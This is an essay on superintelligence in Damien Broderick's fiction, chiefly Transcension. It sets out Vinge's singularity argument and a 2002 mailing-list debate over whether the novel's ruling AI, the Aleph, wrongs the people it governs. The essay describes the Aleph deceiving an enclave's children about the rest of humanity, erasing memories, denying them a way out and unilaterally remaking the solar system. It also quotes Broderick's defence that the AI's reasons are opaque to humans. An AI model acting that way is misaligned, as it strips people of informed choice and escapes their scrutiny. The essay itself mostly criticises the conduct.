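# Superintelligence in Damien Broderick's fiction: Transcension, Godplayers and K-Machines

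## Broderick, the Spike and the problem of writing about greater minds

Damien Broderick (1944–2025) was an Australian novelist, critic and futurist who wrote an early popular book on the technological singularity, a supposed point at which minds greater than human drive change so fast that people living before it cannot foresee what follows. Broderick called it the Spike, after the shape of a steeply rising curve, and between 2002 and 2006 he published three novels set after it. In *Transcension*, a single AI, the Aleph, governs the Earth. In *Godplayers* and *K-Machines*, altered humans fight hostile machine beings across many universes. All three novels portray the kind of mind that Broderick, in his nonfiction, had said humans could not foresee.

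Broderick grew up in a Catholic family in Melbourne, the eldest of six children, and attended a junior seminary before taking a degree in English at Monash University. His first stories appeared in 1964 and his first novel, *Sorcerer's World*, in 1970. He later won both of Australia's main science fiction awards, the Ditmar and the Aurealis, more than once. In Black Gate's obituary, *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944* (2025), Rich Horton thinks Broderick probably coined the phrase "virtual reality" in *The Judas Mandala* (1982). Broderick was also a scholar of the genre, with a doctorate on the semiotics of fiction and science. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Broderick, Damien*, his most influential study may be *Reading by Starlight* (1995), which introduced the term "SF megatext" for the tropes, words and story forms that nearly all science fiction stories draw on. He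 died in Castelo Branco, Portugal, on 19 April 2025, aged 80.

### The argument of *The Spike*

*The Spike* came out in Australia in 1997, and a revised and expanded edition followed in the United States in 2001. Much of its argument comes from Vernor Vinge, the American mathematician and novelist who introduced the idea of the singularity in the 1980s. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) follows a lecture Vinge gave to computing professionals in San Diego in 1995. Vinge began by conceding that no single technology improves forever. Each one follows a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens out. But as one curve flattens, another starts to climb, so the combined curve keeps rising. Vinge expected the trend in computing to last another three decades.

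On that trend, hardware eventually matches the human brain. Optimists thought this would take machines only a hundred or a thousand times better than existing ones, which put the date between 2005 and 2030. Others held that the brain does its processing inside individual cells, in which case the machines would have to be a million times better. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, these estimates differ by at most about twenty years, since a hundredfold gain takes about ten years and a millionfold gain about thirty. The physicist Roger Penrose objected more fundamentally that real intelligence depends on some unknown quantum physics in living neurons, which ordinary computers cannot reproduce. Vinge replied that if the process is physical, engineers can learn it too, perhaps a few decades later.

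The Spike itself comes from machines improving themselves. A machine as capable as a human engineer can work on its own design, and the improved machine can do the same work better and faster. Vinge asked his audience what such a machine would build five months later, and Broderick concluded that, in historical terms, a superhuman machine would follow the human-level one in "the blink of an eye". The result is usually called superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's across all kinds of thinking. Broderick also expected uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer and running it there.

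In the interview Locus' *Damien Broderick* (2005), Broderick said that once machines reach the human level "there's no obvious reason why runaway change has to stop". But a barrier could exist without being obvious, and the idea of one curve taking over from another assumes that engineers will always find another curve. Broderick also told Locus that the argument depends on adequate software as well as hardware, and hardware trends are a poor guide to when that software will arrive.

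He was fairly open about these weaknesses in the book. He warned that projections become less reliable the further ahead they reach, and that forecasters may like exponential curves simply because they are the next thing to try after a straight line. He proposed a "bogosity" score from zero to ten for how much wishful thinking a claim contains. He gave cold fusion about nine, biological evolution zero, and the rising curve towards superintelligence a provisional five.

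As evidence that computing power was surging, Broderick cited the largest known prime number, which grew from 378,632 digits in September 1996 to more than two million in June 1999. But he credited the acceleration to a project that spread the search over many computers on the internet. The record therefore reflects the number of machines taking part as well as the speed of their chips, which makes it weaker evidence of faster chips than he wanted it to be.

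Broderick also gave space to bolder forecasters, including Dan Clemmensen, a systems expert who expected a superintelligence to arise from the internet before May 2006, perhaps after a student set a program to improving itself one night. The economist Robin Hanson called this wishful thinking, since computers had been joining the network for years without any sign of a takeoff. Broderick came to think the date preposterous, but he was persuaded by Clemmensen's point that if progress is exponential or faster, most of the change that leads to the singularity happens in the last year or so before it. Even a correct forecaster would therefore have very little to show a sceptic ten years ahead.

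Publishers Weekly described Broderick as enthusiastic about all this, but noted that, by his own account, some otherwise sympathetic scientists had doubts. The timetable matters less to the novels than the assumption that minds greater than ours will exist.

### The opaque wall

That assumption causes trouble for science fiction writers who extrapolate carefully from present technology. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge thought that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the effect. They "felt an opaque wall across the future", he wrote, because their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future. A writer could once set a galactic empire millions of years ahead and fill in the steps. If superintelligence arrives within a century, writers can no longer extrapolate even as far as a settled solar system.

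Broderick took up the problem in "Terrible Angels: The Singularity and Science Fiction", an essay published in 2012 in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. An earlier essay of nearly the same title appeared in a collection from 2000, two years before *Transcension*, according to the entry in Author Wars' *Terrible Angels*. In the 2012 essay he describes technological history as a series of S-shaped curves, in which each new curve takes over as the last one flattens, and climbs faster. If that is right, he argues, the future offers "no pattern of reasoned expectation to be mapped", only "opacity". A novelist cannot warn readers about the next Chernobyl, because nobody can know beforehand what it would be.

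Extrapolation had a poor record well before anyone blamed superintelligence for its failures, and the essay gives an example. G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, published articles in 1961 and 1985 complaining that science fiction was too conservative. Broderick thought Stine's projections were wildly optimistic and wrong. When he asked Stine in 1996 for an updated view, Stine replied that science fiction was "STILL too conservative".

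Vinge's own solution was to delay the singularity. Broderick reports that Vinge put a devastating plague war into one of his novels to hold back progress, and had artificial intelligence advance at what he suspected was "a snail's pace". Vinge apologised for this, explaining that he needed civilisation to last long enough "to hang a plot on it". Even with the war, the singularity in his story arrives shortly after 2210. Delay gives a novelist some room, but it sets the story mostly before or around the singularity. Broderick wanted to set his novels after it, with the greater minds present and active.

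Writers continued to explore the subject despite this. In 2011 the critic Neil Easterbrook listed the singularity as one of the genre's current obsessions, alongside steampunk and slipstream, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books.

### What opacity means

"Opacity" can refer either to the future or to a mind. In *The Spike* and "Terrible Angels", Broderick wrote of a future that goes opaque, meaning that people before the singularity cannot predict the world after it. In discussions of his fiction, the more useful sense is the claim that humans cannot understand the reasons of a mind far above their own. One problem can occur without the other. Someone who lives after the Spike can see how things turned out but may still have no idea why the machine in charge arranged them that way.

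A hostile mind can be perfectly understandable, though hostility is easy to confuse with opacity. Everyone in a besieged city knows what the army outside wants. An indifferent mind can be understandable too. If an AI covered the world's farmland with solar panels because it wanted electricity and did not care about farmers, that would be a catastrophe, but any farmer could explain the AI's reasons. An opaque mind might care about people a great deal and still act in ways they could not follow.

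Secrecy is probably the hardest of these to tell apart from opacity in practice, since in both cases people do not know why the machine acts. If the machine explained itself fully and honestly, taking as long as its listeners liked, they would come to understand a secret reason but not an opaque one, which is beyond their grasp. People who have only the machine's word for it cannot run this test, because an opaque mind would truthfully tell them "You would not understand," and a secretive one would say the same if it wanted the questions to stop.

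Broderick himself conflated some of these ideas. He told Locus that one way for science fiction to handle hyperintelligences is to make them "strictly unintelligible to us", then added, in ruder words, that they would understand us but not care. Their being unintelligible to us doesn't imply that they wouldn't care about us. The distinction matters for *Transcension*, because anyone who defends the Aleph by appealing to its opacity needs it to be both well-meaning and beyond our understanding.

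The interview also suggests a reason, besides their greater ability, why superintelligent minds might be hard for us to understand. Broderick expected machine minds to lack anything much like our unconscious processes and our inheritance from apes. Humans often understand one another through what they share, such as fear, hunger, jealousy and the wish to be liked. A mind without that inheritance could be hard to read even if it were no cleverer than we are. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence grown from a human mind, as the Aleph is, might be somewhat easier to read than one built from nothing.

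Opacity also arguably comes in degrees. A child cannot follow the reasoning behind chemotherapy but can understand that the doctors want to cure the patient. A superintelligence might likewise have methods that nobody could follow and aims that it could state in a sentence. A novelist could still write a good deal about a mind if only its methods were opaque. If its aims are opaque too, the novelist can show what it does and how people react, but any motive given in the text will really be a human one.

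### Three ways the story could go

In the interview, Broderick sketched three outcomes for a world with such minds. He used the first in *Transcension*. At the moment of the Spike, he said, the new intelligence offers to upload everyone into a "superior, highly gratifying form of retro-reality", and most people accept.

The second comes from *Golem XIV*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, in which a military supercomputer lectures humans about their limitations and then falls silent. Broderick summarised this kind of ending as the AIs going mad, switching themselves off or physically disappearing. The third is the premise of *Godplayers* and *K-Machines*, where the AIs "actually rewrite the computational basis of reality". In these novels the universe runs on something like a computation, and a sufficiently capable mind can edit it.

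He offered these as possibilities and gave no odds. They also give a novelist practical ways to write about minds too opaque to portray directly. If most people accept an offer of uploading, the story can follow those who refused, who can be ordinary characters with ordinary reasons. If the machines vanish, the author never has to explain what they were thinking. Rewriting reality changes the setting so much that the story can become an adventure among beings with enormous powers and recognisable quarrels. In each case the reader mostly sees a superintelligence through its effects on more familiar characters.

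In his 2005 Locus interview, Broderick worried most about people and the years before any of this could happen. "We've probably got two or three decades", he said, to deal with poverty, pollution, greed and "mad dog corporatization". He thought new technologies might solve many of these problems, but feared the world might not get through the decades needed to develop them. Advanced warfare was fun for a twelve-year-old reader, but he found the prospect of it either silly or terrifying.

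### The word "transcension"

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2004) took the word "transcension" from Broderick's 2002 novel and the writings of the futurist John Smart, and applied it to any fundamental change that technology brings about in the nature of life and mind. He treated a singularity as one kind of transcension, caused by runaway acceleration. Technology might also advance at a steady or even slowing pace and still transform what it is like to be a thinking creature ten thousand years from now. Goertzel thought a singularity extremely likely, but wanted his ethical arguments to hold whether or not one occurred.

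He was also less willing than Broderick to stop speculating at the opaque wall. He conceded that human brains may have little chance of picturing the new order in any detail, but thought it would be foolish not to try, because choices made now might decide which of several futures comes about. He admitted that he could not tell how likely this was. The route might matter little if every route leads to the same end state, or if other minds already occupy the place where humanity would arrive.

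Smart is now associated with a quite different idea, the transcension hypothesis, which holds that advanced alien civilisations retreat into ever smaller and denser forms of computing and so disappear from view. Broderick's novel uses the word more narrowly than either Goertzel or Smart, for a single event at the end of the book in which the Aleph remakes the solar system and passes beyond our universe. As Goertzel describes it, the AI decides that maintaining human lives on Earth does not fit with its other goals, and uploads everyone so that it can more easily keep them safe and help them develop. Goertzel at first assumed that the novel's humans were already uploads living in a simulation, but Broderick, who saw an early version of the essay, told him that the book clearly gives them real bodies on the real Earth.

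## Transcension: a world governed by one AI

*Transcension* appeared in February 2002 and is set late in the twenty-first century, when an AI called the Aleph runs the Earth and few people still live there in the flesh. The two main characters are Amanda, a daredevil violinist from a high-tech society, and Mathewmark, a farm boy from a neighboring religious community. At first, neither knows much about the Aleph.

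### From a murdered man to the Aleph

The Aleph's history begins in 2004, when a gang kills Mohammed Abdel-Malik, apparently because he is rich. He goes into cryonic storage, frozen in the hope that later medicine can revive him, and stays there throughout the AI's rise. The novel's publisher, Tor Publishing Group, describes his mind as "the seed for Aleph". Broderick (2002), in *Re*, a reply to readers on a mailing list, confirmed that the Aleph started out as an uploaded human. The frozen brain presumably supplied the pattern for a mind running on a computer, which then grew far beyond the original man. Kirkus Reviews (2002) describes the Aleph as "godlike" and still evolving by the time of the main story.

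Abdel-Malik himself wakes about seventy years after his murder and becomes a magistrate. No one else frozen in the early twenty-first century has been revived. He has two successors, the AI that rules the planet and the judge who deals with delinquents under its rule. According to Publishers Weekly's *Transcension*, the judge knows that an AI controls the world and may even be producing the sensations that persuade him the world exists.

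Reviewers disagree about what Abdel-Malik did in his first life. Kirkus Reviews describes him as a Lebanese-born judge, while Publishers Weekly describes him as a scientist who had been trying to create artificial intelligence. Passages that a reader quotes on the novel's Goodreads page fit the scientist a little better, or at least a man with public opinions about technology. In one, Abdel-Malik tells an interviewer that "machines or tailored organisms will provide all our wants", and that people will work only at jobs they choose. In another, the interviewer asks whether a planet of rich, ageless people would be dreary, like Florida forever. He concedes that it could be, and that the thought is scary. He later wakes in something like the world he predicted, where a bored young woman keeps turning up in his courtroom.

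How the Aleph came to power is less clear. According to Kirkus Reviews, humans gave it control of their destiny. The Australian critic Russell Blackford writes in *Post-human Futures* that the Earth "has fallen under the benevolent control" of the AI, which leaves open whether anyone agreed to this. Broderick told Locus that most people accepted the AI's offer of uploading. Accepting it did not necessarily mean choosing who would govern those who stayed behind.

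### The people who stayed

According to Hachette Australia's *Transcension*, a later publisher's plot outline, the offer left the Earth "largely bereft of humans". The uploaded majority live in a virtual world. Those who declined live in enclaves that the Aleph has set aside for people who want to do without some or all advanced technology. Blackford notes that the enclaves differ greatly in how much technology they have given up, and the story focuses on two that are near opposites.

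Mathewmark's home is the Valley of the God of One's Choice, whose residents may hold any faith, provided they have chosen faith over technology. A reader's review on LibraryThing's *Damien Broderick (1944–2025)* lists evangelical Christians, Buddhists, Wiccans and even a Communist, living together in apparent harmony. The residents farm, regard machines as the devil's work and give their sons names like Mathewmark and Lukenjon, which combine the names of the four gospels. They are less free of technology than they believe. The same reader noticed talking animals and hybrid plants that nobody in the valley seems to mind, and a reader on Goodreads mentions a mule named Ebeeneezer, obviously a product of genetic engineering.

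Amanda's society uses a great deal of technology, including supersonic trains that float on magnets. It also prolongs childhood. Amanda is nearly thirty but still legally and physically an adolescent, because medicine has delayed her puberty and the law withholds adult status until thirty. The novel's word for someone in this condition is "pender". She is a violinist and a gifted mathematician, and she spends much of her energy on dangerous stunts meant to impress the crowd at the Mall, where her friends gather.

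Amanda's people also live in an enclave, though from the valley they look like the modern world. Wei Dai (2002), in *Re*, a post to the same mailing list, calls them the "Renounciators" and explains that they do not know about the rest of humanity. They too have given up part of what technology could offer, and the Aleph hides this from them. Dai infers that the founders must have asked the AI to remove certain knowledge from their minds and to keep up the deception afterwards, though their children made no such request.

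The ignorance seems to include the state of AI itself. In his review *BOOK*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) suggested lending the novel to a friend and then remarking how odd it is that AI has made so little progress in fifty years. The joke depends on the reader wondering whether he, too, lives in an enclave. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with building a safe superintelligence.

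### What the Aleph decides and what it leaves to people

The Aleph set the enclaves aside, maintains the deception, and determines who can cross from one way of life to another. Someone from the valley may leave and join Amanda's people, but according to Dai, Amanda's people have no right to join the uploaded majority until something forces the Aleph to stop deceiving them and give them the choice. The Aleph also decides when the arrangement will end.

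Within the boundaries, people mostly run their own affairs. The valley's residents ban machines and condemn medical treatments that offend their beliefs. Amanda's society sets its own age of adulthood and brings offenders before a human magistrate, who gives ordinary punishments. When Amanda and her friend Vikram Singh break into a freight terminal to hitch a ride on a train, Abdel-Malik confines her to her home, cuts off her communications and bars her from the Mall.

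The Aleph doesn't appear to enforce these restrictions. Amanda hacks her way around them and plans a second attempt, and in the plot summaries by Kirkus Reviews and Hachette Australia, no machine stops her, though an AI capable of managing the planet presumably could. The Aleph seems to let people make their own mistakes, including fatal ones, and a human magistrate can still ground a thirty-year-old teenager. It seems to keep the largest decisions to itself, including whether the solar system will continue to exist.

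Blackford describes the Aleph as chafing at its limits and looking for a way to greater power and freedom. Tor Publishing Group compares the AI to the three main human characters, all of them struggling to find themselves and fulfil their potential. So the Aleph is growing up, as Amanda is, but because it rules this world, its growth has much larger consequences for everyone else.

### The train, the accident and the rebuilt brain

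Amanda's second plan is to ride a train from beneath the valley to the next city. A tower has recently risen at the valley's centre, and the residents take it for a tool of temptation. It is apparently the top of a ventilation shaft for a supersonic railway under construction far below. Amanda wants to climb down the shaft with Vikram and drop onto a passing train.

She needs help from inside to do that, so she sends a tiny flying robot, a "Liar bee", to talk into Mathewmark's ear. He already resents the narrowness of valley life, and he agrees to get the two of them to the shaft. Vikram dies in the attempt, and Mathewmark suffers severe brain damage.

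Doctors in the outside world save Mathewmark by replacing the damaged tissue with artificial parts. Kirkus Reviews describes a brain "rebuilt of computer circuitry". His own people condemn the treatment. Abdel-Malik orders Amanda to look after the young man she has injured, which keeps the pair together and advances their awkward romance.

The new circuitry also puts Mathewmark in contact with the Aleph. Hachette Australia calls the realm he explores the "Alephverse" and promises that what he finds there is uncanny and sometimes very funny. Broderick gives the most direct access to the world's most powerful machine to a boy whose community thinks machines are wicked. The choice is partly a joke, but it also helps Broderick portray a mind that humans cannot understand. Mathewmark approaches the Aleph only after his own brain has become partly a machine, so his access doesn't imply that an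 ordinary person could understand what he understands. And because he is ignorant of technology, the reader can learn along with him.

These abilities let him and Amanda discover what the Aleph is planning. By the end, Amanda has also graduated to adulthood, and her clipped teenage slang has given way to more sophisticated speech.

### Two events that both look like the singularity

Two great changes frame the novel, and they are easy to confuse because people have called each of them the singularity. The first, the mass uploading at the Spike, is in the characters' past.

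The second comes at the climax, when the Aleph dismantles the solar system and passes into what Hachette Australia describes as a "hyperuniverse beyond ours". The outline calls this event "the Singularity, at last, the Transcension". By Broderick's usual definition, the singularity had arrived decades earlier, when a greater-than-human mind took charge. The transcension happens after that mind has outgrown the world it governs.

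The two events also treat people differently. In the first, individuals could refuse, and the enclaves exist because some did. Accounts of the second seem to conflict. Dai writes that the Aleph eventually gives Amanda's people the choice it had denied them, while in Goertzel's account the AI uploads everyone. Hachette Australia's outline says that everyone lives happily ever after, for "rather mindboggling values of 'lives' and 'happily'". Perhaps Amanda's people choose whether to join the wider human world, and everyone is uploaded afterwards. But a person can hardly go on farming in the valley after the planet has gone, so any right to refuse must by then have meant much less than it did the first time.

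Some readers finished the book unsure how much of it physically happens. One Goodreads reader summed up the ending as "It isn't all real" and lowered her rating because she found it a cop-out. Another quotes a late passage in which a narrator wonders whether it matters if the "I" who feels things is "no more than a rush of bytes in some memory space". Broderick clarified to Goertzel that people in the enclaves have real bodies, but that doesn't cover every scene. Dai mentions that the Aleph repeatedly simulates the judge's reunion with his wife, so at least part of Abdel-Malik's story takes place inside the machine.

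### Telling the story through humans

Blackford reviewed the novel alongside Greg Egan's *Schild's Ladder* and identified an artistic problem that the two books share. Readers may neither understand nor care about beings far more advanced than they are. Broderick's main answer is to have human characters take turns narrating. Amanda's chapters leave out articles and many other small words to imitate her slang. Mathewmark's are quaint and rural, and Abdel-Malik's are the closest to ordinary present-day English.

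The novel mostly leaves its technology unexplained. In a blog review also titled *Transcension*, Mitchell Howe (2005) links this to a convention that Broderick shares with Vinge and Egan, in which minds much smarter than ours devise the machines, so we might not understand an explanation if we had one. Howe admits that the convention is controversial. It makes a novelist's work easier, because it would also excuse a technology that the author hadn't thought through.

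Broderick also opened sections with quotations from real people, including Yudkowsky, Bill Joy and the Unabomber. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued in 2000 that humanity should give up some dangerous lines of research, including work on intelligent machines. The Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Howe suspected that the novel was partly a reply to "AI naysayers". That is plausible if the term means people who oppose AI, but less so if it means people who think AI is impossible, because Joy and Kaczynski both took the prospect seriously enough to fear it. The quotations seem to represent the range of attitudes that the enclaves put into practice, from building the greater mind to renouncing machines altogether.

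One of these epigraphs comes from Yudkowsky's post on a futurist mailing list, and the book ends with a brief plug for his institute. He disclosed both in his review. He also thought parts of the novel echoed discussions on SL4, a mailing list about the singularity.

### Where the novel came from

The Aleph predates these debates, since Broderick traced its basic background to "Resurrection", a story he published in 1981. According to the entry for "Taming of the Truth Machine" in AustLit, a database of Australian literature, "Resurrection" reworked that 1967 story and, by the critic Brian Stableford's account, inverted its ending. A radio play based on the same material, published in 2012, gives an idea of the plot. Thugs kick an aged Nobel laureate to death on a pavement. He lies frozen for centuries and wakes in a placid future where a computer, the Truth Machine, commands the world. He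 cannot tell whether he is in a utopia or an "oppressive horror-heaven". Abdel-Malik's murder and awakening follow the same outline.

Before *Transcension* there was a shorter novel about its young lovers, Mathewmark and Amanda, and the liar bees. It went missing until somebody recovered it from an old disk. It came out in 2015 with an introduction and an afterword by Broderick, as Fantastic Fiction's *The Valley of the God of Our Choice, Inc* reports. Author Wars' *The Valley of the God of Our Choice, Inc* credits the novel to Broderick and the Australian novelist Rory Barnes and gives its length as 174 pages, about half that of the 2002 hardback of *Transcension*. The publisher's description describes a culture clash between "machine-hating fundamentalists and haughty high-tech urbanites" and doesn't mention the Aleph.

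*Transcension* probably came from joining the comedy of the valley to the much older story of the murdered man and the ruling machine. Broderick's remarks about authorship also suggest this. He called the book "a weird blend of inputs" from himself, Barnes and his wife, Barbara Lamar, and regretted that marketing had left only his name on the cover. He insisted that the Aleph was all his own work, but did not specify who contributed what to the rest.

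### Reviews and awards

Reviewers liked the ideas more consistently than the prose. Kirkus Reviews called the book "pretentious" but frequently brilliant, and complained of windy sermons and cumbersome experiments with language. Howe found the valley the most compelling part, but he thought Amanda's dialect got in the reader's way and disliked the late switches to minor characters' viewpoints. Blackford also found the slang off-putting at first but soon got used to it. He admired the contrasting narrators and considered the novel a carefully refined thought experiment, though not the easiest place for newcomers to start.

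The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer enjoyed *Transcension* as a light-hearted cross between Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End*, in which humanity evolves into something else under alien supervision, and the teen film *Clueless*. The reviewer took its message to be that change is more exciting than frightening, and expected readers to finish the book confident that people can cope, even though the Earth comes apart in the story.

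None of these four reviewers objected to the way the Aleph governs. They may have been avoiding spoilers, since the deception of Amanda's people is one of the book's surprises, and Howe observed that much of the suspense comes from wanting to know how its world is structured. But Blackford used the word "benevolent" without qualification.

Yudkowsky worried that *Transcension* might leave ordinary science fiction readers "totally confused", while one Goodreads reader thought anyone familiar with the singularity would see everything coming. Yudkowsky rated it two-thirds as good as Egan's *Permutation City*, which he meant as high praise. The book won the 2002 Aurealis Award for best science fiction novel and, according to AustLit, was shortlisted for the 2003 Ditmar.

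## Is the Aleph's rule good for the people under it?

The published reviewers mostly did not address this question, but readers on the Extropians mailing list took it up within months. The extropians were a movement that wanted to use science to overcome the limits of human biology. According to James Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism*, they founded the list in 1991 and it attracted thousands of subscribers. Their principles included tolerance, diversity and individual liberty, so subscribers were likely to challenge an AI that deceives people.

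Three people took part in the exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 22, was the Singularity Institute research fellow whose words and employer appear in the novel. Wei Dai was a computer engineer who in 1998 had proposed a form of digital money called b-money. Broderick wrote from an address in the University of Melbourne's English department.

In a review posted on 19 February 2002, Yudkowsky called *Transcension* "a darned good book" but had "issues with Aleph". When he first met the character, he said "no" five times while banging his palm against his forehead. He urged readers to keep going because things improve by the end, though he thought the book never adequately explained some earlier events.

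On 21 May Dai asked the list to explain some events in the book that puzzled him. Yudkowsky answered, and Broderick replied to Yudkowsky. Searches did not find Yudkowsky's answer, so its argument has to be pieced together from four short passages that Broderick quoted. In them Yudkowsky repeats that the Aleph is not his work and notes that it began as an uploaded human. He says it behaves "in a humanishly cruel sort of way" and does not seem to follow "volitional-Friendliness rules".

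### What volitional Friendliness required

Volitional Friendliness was Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligence should help people according to their own will. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the AI must not cause pain, death or alteration that a person has not agreed to, and should try to intervene when it sees this happening. It should also try to fulfil people's requests if they do not hurt anyone else. In this scheme, a person's own will settles most hard moral questions. Death, for example, might be wrong only because the person does not want to die.

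Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with an extreme case, a superintelligence he called a Sysop, which acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. Under a Sysop, killing or altering someone without their permission would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics. He thought people objected because they confused physical power with social power. An AI could have complete control over matter and still never give anyone orders.

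The Sysop has a lot in common with the Aleph. Yudkowsky imagined Earth as a haven for "Luddite biological humans", where the Sysop stayed on to stop the residents from tormenting or absorbing one another. So he probably didn't object to the Aleph just because it runs the planet or lets some people live without advanced technology. He hoped the Sysop's presence on Earth would be "utterly unobtrusive", but an overseer can be unobtrusive without hiding the rest of humanity from people, as the Aleph hides it from Amanda's people.

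Less than a month after the exchange, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: QUES: CFAI*, a post to the SL4 list, that volitional Friendliness, with freedom as the central good, was still the best model of morality he had. He was already leaning slightly towards an AI that respected freedom but also had moral views of its own. His 1999 post *Re: Posthuman mind control* had defined freedom as "the ability to make choices based on knowledge". By that definition, keeping a secret from someone can take away as much of her freedom as locking her in.

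### Children who never agreed

Dai put most of his objections as questions, though he stated flatly that deceiving one's children "should not be allowed". Together they amount to an argument:

1. The Aleph's arrangement gives the children of Amanda's society a false picture of the world.
2. They never agreed to it.
3. They have no right to leave and join the rest of humanity.
4. Keeping people ignorant without their agreement, and without a way out, wrongs them.

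Therefore the arrangement wrongs these children.

No child agrees to an upbringing. Parents choose their children's language and religion, and the usual defence is that somebody has to choose and the child can reconsider later. That defence works fairly well for Mathewmark's valley, where children are taught that machines are wicked but know there is a world outside and may go and live in it. Amanda is nearly thirty and still can't reconsider, because she doesn't know there is an alternative. Even if the Aleph would release anyone who asked, nobody would ask to go to a place they had never heard of.

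One possible defence of the deception is that the enclave could not survive without it. Its founders apparently wanted a society in which the great change had never happened, and that is hard to keep up if everyone knows it has. But the valley survives even though its people are allowed to leave. Amanda's people already like technology, so they might find it harder to turn down the rest. If so, the enclave lasts only because its members have no choice, and it isn't obvious why the founders' wish for such a community should outweigh their grandchildren's interest in choosing for themselves.

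Ignorance can do great harm to people in the enclave, even though life there mostly seems good for Amanda. Her friend Vikram dies in a stunt. Most people in their world had accepted an offer of uploading, but presumably nobody ever told him about it.

Dai asked why the Aleph "allowed" parents to deceive their children, a word that may understate the Aleph's part. If the founders really had the Aleph erase their own knowledge, they were not lying to their children afterwards, because they believed what they taught. Only the Aleph knew the truth, so the Aleph itself was deceiving the children.

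Under Volitional Friendliness, people may ask the AI to change what is their own, presumably including their memories. The founders' request fairly clearly went beyond this, because it also covered the minds of people who did not yet exist and so could not be asked.

### Deceiving someone at her own request

The founders are a harder case. Dai asked separately why the Aleph should deceive someone "just because a past version of him requested it".

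Someone going to a party might make a similar request, asking a friend to hide her car keys until morning, whatever she says later. Most of us would think the friend should do it, because the partygoer is sober when she asks and will be less fit to decide by midnight. A founder of the enclave also decides beforehand, when she knows more than she will later. But her ignorance may last for the rest of her life rather than one night, and she will be sane throughout.

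Yudkowsky's principles can support either answer. In the June post he counted truth, along with life and joy, among the things that individuals may legitimately value differently. He wrote that if someone says "I want to die", that person's opinion overrides the value Yudkowsky sees in life. By the same reasoning, a founder's wish not to know the truth should override the value anyone else puts on it.

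Yudkowsky also seemed open to consent given in advance. *Creating Friendly AI* quotes a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which a citizen who goes mad can suffer for many thousands of years because their mind is too damaged to authorise help. Yudkowsky asked in brackets whether the citizen had not authorised it beforehand. But that permission would help someone regain the ability to choose, whereas the founder uses her freedom to give up the knowledge that her later choices would depend on.

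Much therefore depends on the terms of the request. Suppose the founder makes it at forty, and the Aleph agrees to deceive her permanently. By seventy she may have grandchildren, different beliefs and a life-threatening illness, and she might now want to be uploaded. The Aleph would know all this and say nothing. People can usually ask to be released from an arrangement when their circumstances change, but she can't, because she doesn't remember requesting it. This is roughly the arrangement in the novel, until events force the Aleph to end the deception and offer a choice.

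The Aleph could instead tell everyone the truth at adulthood. This would mainly help the children, and it would answer Dai's complaint about the right to leave. But they would still have been deceived for thirty years, and by then their friends and work would all be inside the enclave. Anyone who learned the truth and stayed would also have to either forget it again or help keep it from the young. If the adults kept the secret, they would themselves be deceiving their children, and the enclave would no longer be the innocent place its founders asked for.

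Third, the Aleph could restore the founder's memory every ten years, ask whether she wants to go on, and do as she says. She could change her mind, and she would never be more than ten years from an informed decision. This seems by far the most defensible version, though she would have to trust the Aleph to restore everything relevant and put the question fairly. People born in the enclave would need their first offer at adulthood, because until then they have made no informed decision to renew. An AI that can run the planet could surely manage this, which makes the arrangement in the novel harder to excuse.

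In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky soon revised his standard for what a Friendly AI should aim for. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* describes the core of the new standard as what people would choose if they "knew more, thought faster". Amanda's people do badly by that standard too. To apply it, the Aleph would have to ask what they would want if they knew about the rest of humanity, which it hides from them. The founder's case is less clear, since she did know and still chose to forget.

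### The judge's repeated reunion

Dai began by writing that the Aleph's endless simulation of the judge's reunion with his wife "makes no sense to me". A reunion sounds kind, and even an endless series of them might be pleasant.

Whether the repetition is cruel depends partly on what the judge remembers. If he remembers every earlier run, it could become torture. If he remembers none of them, he never gets bored and may be happy every time, but the Aleph restarts the scene after the couple meet, so they never get the life together that people hope for from a reunion. He also can't agree to this, because if he knew about the repetitions, he would not be living through the same scene.

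All this assumes that the simulated judge is conscious. Yudkowsky wanted his Sysop to stop anyone from creating "a tormentable AI on their home computer", so he would not have accepted simulation as an excuse for the scene.

Neither Broderick's reply nor the passages he quoted from Yudkowsky explain why the Aleph keeps replaying the moment when the judge, Abdel-Malik, gets his wife back. It may be adjusting the scene until it comes out right. A more personal but speculative explanation is that the Aleph, which grew from Abdel-Malik's mind, may in a sense remember her too, and replays the scene much as a widower might if he could. That would fit Yudkowsky's odd word "humanishly", since using another person to relive one's own past is a recognisably human kind of cruelty.

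### Opacity as a defence

Replying to the four passages in order, Broderick called "none of my work" a "very odd remark", since the Aleph was clearly all his own work, as the name on the cover showed. He added that Bill Joy and the Unabomber, whom the novel also quotes, had better reason to disown the Aleph but had not written in to do so. He answered "Just so" to the point that the Aleph began as an uploaded human.

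He was more tentative about the charge of cruelty. "Maybe not", he wrote, suggesting that this might only be how "the limited minds of humans" interpret what the Aleph does. He agreed that it was not following volitional Friendliness, but added that it was not following the rules of voodoo, boxing or Hindu table manners either. He wrote that it followed only "the opaque-to-humans rules presumably motivating" such a complex mind.

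Broderick could have said what the Aleph wanted, but he wrote "presumably" and speculated about his own character as a reader would. Howe later noted that the novel leaves its technology unexplained, and Broderick treated the Aleph's conduct the same way.

He had a point. A dog at the vet's may wrongly feel that its owner has betrayed it. But if humans cannot understand the Aleph's reasons, they can't conclude from how it seems to them that it is either cruel or kind. The valley, the offer of uploading and the happy ending might each have a purpose as obscure as that of the judge's reunion. Blackford's word "benevolent" would then have no better support than Yudkowsky's "cruel", and nobody could tell whether the Aleph's rule was good for people.

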